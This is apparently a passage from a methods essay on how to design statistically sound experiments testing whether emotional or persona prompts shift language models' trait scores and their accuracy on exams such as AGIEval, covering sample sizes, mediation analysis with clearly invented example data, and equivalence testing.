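| Share of answers that flip | Questions for a 2-point shift | Questions for a 4-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 980 | 245 |
| 10% | 1,960 | 490 |
| 30% | 5,880 | 1,470 |

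If 10% of the answers to 1,960 questions flip between right and wrong, a 2-point drop in accuracy means that about 118 go from right to wrong and 78 go from wrong to right. The seven English AGIEval tasks have 2,340 questions, which is enough to detect such a drop if 10% of answers flip, but not if 30% do, which is roughly the share that flipped in one of the persona experiments.

Averaging repeated answers to each question helps because the random flips partly cancel. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a programming test with 164 questions. To be significant, a difference between two models must reach 11 points if the comparison ignores the pairing, 8 points if it uses the pairing, and 2 to 4 points if it also averages many answers per question.

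Kotawala points out two ways to miscalculate how many questions a study needs. The first is to apply a simple correction for pairing to a result for unpaired data, which gives about half the correct number with three common sources of sample-size calculations. The second is to treat related questions as independent, when they provide less information. When Kotawala grouped the questions in MMLU-Pro by subject, the number of neighbouring pairs of models on the leaderboard that the test couldn't reliably separate rose from four to six out of nine. AGIEval's reading questions are also related, because several of them share a passage.

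### Ten contexts are ten observations

Asking more questions after a prompt about divorce gives a better estimate of how that prompt affects accuracy. It doesn't show whether unhappy events in general lower accuracy, or whether prompts that change a trait more also change accuracy more. For testing those claims, each prompt counts as one observation, however many questions follow it.

Suppose the true shifts differ between cues with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and the researchers test $K$ cues on $N$ questions each. If each cue has its own comparison run, the standard error of the average shift is about

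$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{f}{KN}}.$$

If $\tau$ is 2 points and 10% of answers flip, a study with ten cues and 2,340 questions has a standard error of 0.67 points. Unlimited questions would reduce it only to 0.63, but ten more cues would reduce it to 0.47.

With ten cues, a correlation must reach about 0.63 to be significant, and a study would need about 85 cues for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. PTCBench's ten exam contexts provide less evidence than ten independent cues would, because they combine only three life events with different places. Zheng and colleagues tested 162 roles, so using a large set of cues is practical.

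Testing many traits and tasks also makes false alarms more likely. Five traits and seven tasks make 35 comparisons. If no trait affects accuracy on any task and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% threshold is $1 - 0.95^{35}$, or about 83%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by 35. This raises the 1.96 in the formula to about 3.19 and roughly doubles the number of questions needed, from 1,960 to about 4,100 in the 2-point example. Researchers can avoid this increase by naming one main comparison before running the study and treating the rest as exploratory.

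### Splitting the effect with mediation analysis

Mediation analysis splits a cue's total effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, here the trait, and the remainder. The following data are invented and much tidier than real results would be. Each row shows one wording of a prompt, the sum of the model's answers to the trait's questionnaire items, and the model's accuracy in percent.

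| Prompt | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo A | 42 | 34 | 79.2 |
| Placebo B | 46 | 30 | 80.0 |
| Placebo C | 50 | 26 | 80.8 |
| Divorce A | 32 | 44 | 76.2 |
| Divorce B | 36 | 40 | 77.0 |
| Divorce C | 40 | 36 | 77.8 |

Average accuracy is 80 under the placebo and 77 under the divorce prompt, so the total shift is −3 points. Average Conscientiousness falls from 46 to 36, so $a = -10$. Within each group of three prompts, accuracy rises by 0.2 points for each point of Conscientiousness, so $b = 0.2$. The effect through Conscientiousness is $ab = -2$, and the remaining effect of the cue is $c = -3 - (-2) = -1$. According to this analysis, two thirds of the drop in accuracy comes from lower Conscientiousness.

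The Neuroticism column shows why that conclusion is unsafe. Neuroticism rises by one point each time Conscientiousness falls by one, so an analysis using only Neuroticism would also attribute two thirds of the drop in accuracy to Neuroticism. If an analysis used both traits, any division of the effect between them would fit the data equally well. Real traits move together less perfectly, but GPT-4o-mini's Extraversion, Agreeableness and Neuroticism all changed substantially under PTCBench's divorce prompt.

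The analysis also fails if the cue and the trait never vary separately. With only the two B rows, the drop could come entirely from the trait or entirely from the rest of the cue. Using several wordings may not solve this, because the researchers didn't set the trait level of each wording. If Divorce A is the most distracting text, the slope of 0.2 could reflect distraction.

Random errors in the trait score would make the analysis underestimate the trait's effect. If a third of the variation in Conscientiousness scores within each group were noise, the estimated slope would shrink from 0.2 to about 0.13. The analysis would then attribute only 1.3 points of the drop to the trait and 1.7 to the rest of the cue, when the true amounts were 2 and 1.

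### Holding the trait fixed

An experiment can avoid most of these problems by stopping the cue from changing the trait. The researchers add text or activation steering that keeps the trait scores at their placebo level under the divorce prompt. They also add it to the placebo prompt, in case the text or steering affects accuracy by itself. The invented example might continue like this.

| | Placebo | Divorce | Shift |
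|---|---|---|---|
| Trait free to change | 80.0 | 77.0 | −3.0 |
| Trait held | 79.5 | 78.5 | −1.0 |

Holding the trait fixed lowers accuracy by half a point under the placebo, but comparing scores within the bottom row cancels out that drop. The shift in accuracy is 2 points smaller when the trait can't move, so those 2 points depend on the trait. Detecting this difference between the two shifts takes about 3,920 questions if 10% of answers flip in each row and the flips are independent.

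Yu and colleagues have already done the questionnaire part of this experiment and would only need to add the exam. They combined preset traits with situations in their prompts to GPT-4o-mini, and a preset of high Neuroticism stopped the divorce prompt from raising that trait.

The main weakness is that researchers can hold only the questionnaire score constant, not the trait itself. Steering experiments have changed models' self-reports without changing their behaviour, so the score might stay the same even if the way the model works has changed. Using both a prompt and steering to hold the trait constant would help, since the two methods are unlikely to have the same side effects.

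### What would count against a personality effect?

A study must first show that the prompt changes the trait score. If the score is the same after the divorce prompt as after the placebo, the exam can't test whether personality is the cause.

If the divorce prompt lowers accuracy by 3 points, the clearest evidence against a personality effect would be the same 3-point drop when the trait is held constant. The personality explanation would also fail if the placebo prompt lowered accuracy as much as the divorce prompt, or if high and low settings of every trait gave the same accuracy despite very different self-reports.

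An equivalence test can show that two prompts give the same accuracy to within a margin set in advance, by checking whether the data rule out any larger difference. A non-significant difference is not enough, because a small study can miss a real one. Ku used a margin of 2 points on 1,037 LSAT questions. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, all nine comparisons between prompts fell within it. The two small models showed no significant differences either, but none of their comparisons passed the equivalence test, because their answers varied too much.

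If 10% of answers flip and the true shift is zero, a study needs about 2,140 questions for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points. The seven English AGIEval tasks together have just enough questions for one such comparison. Showing equivalence would not rule out a personality effect of one point, but an effect that small would matter little to anyone choosing a prompt.
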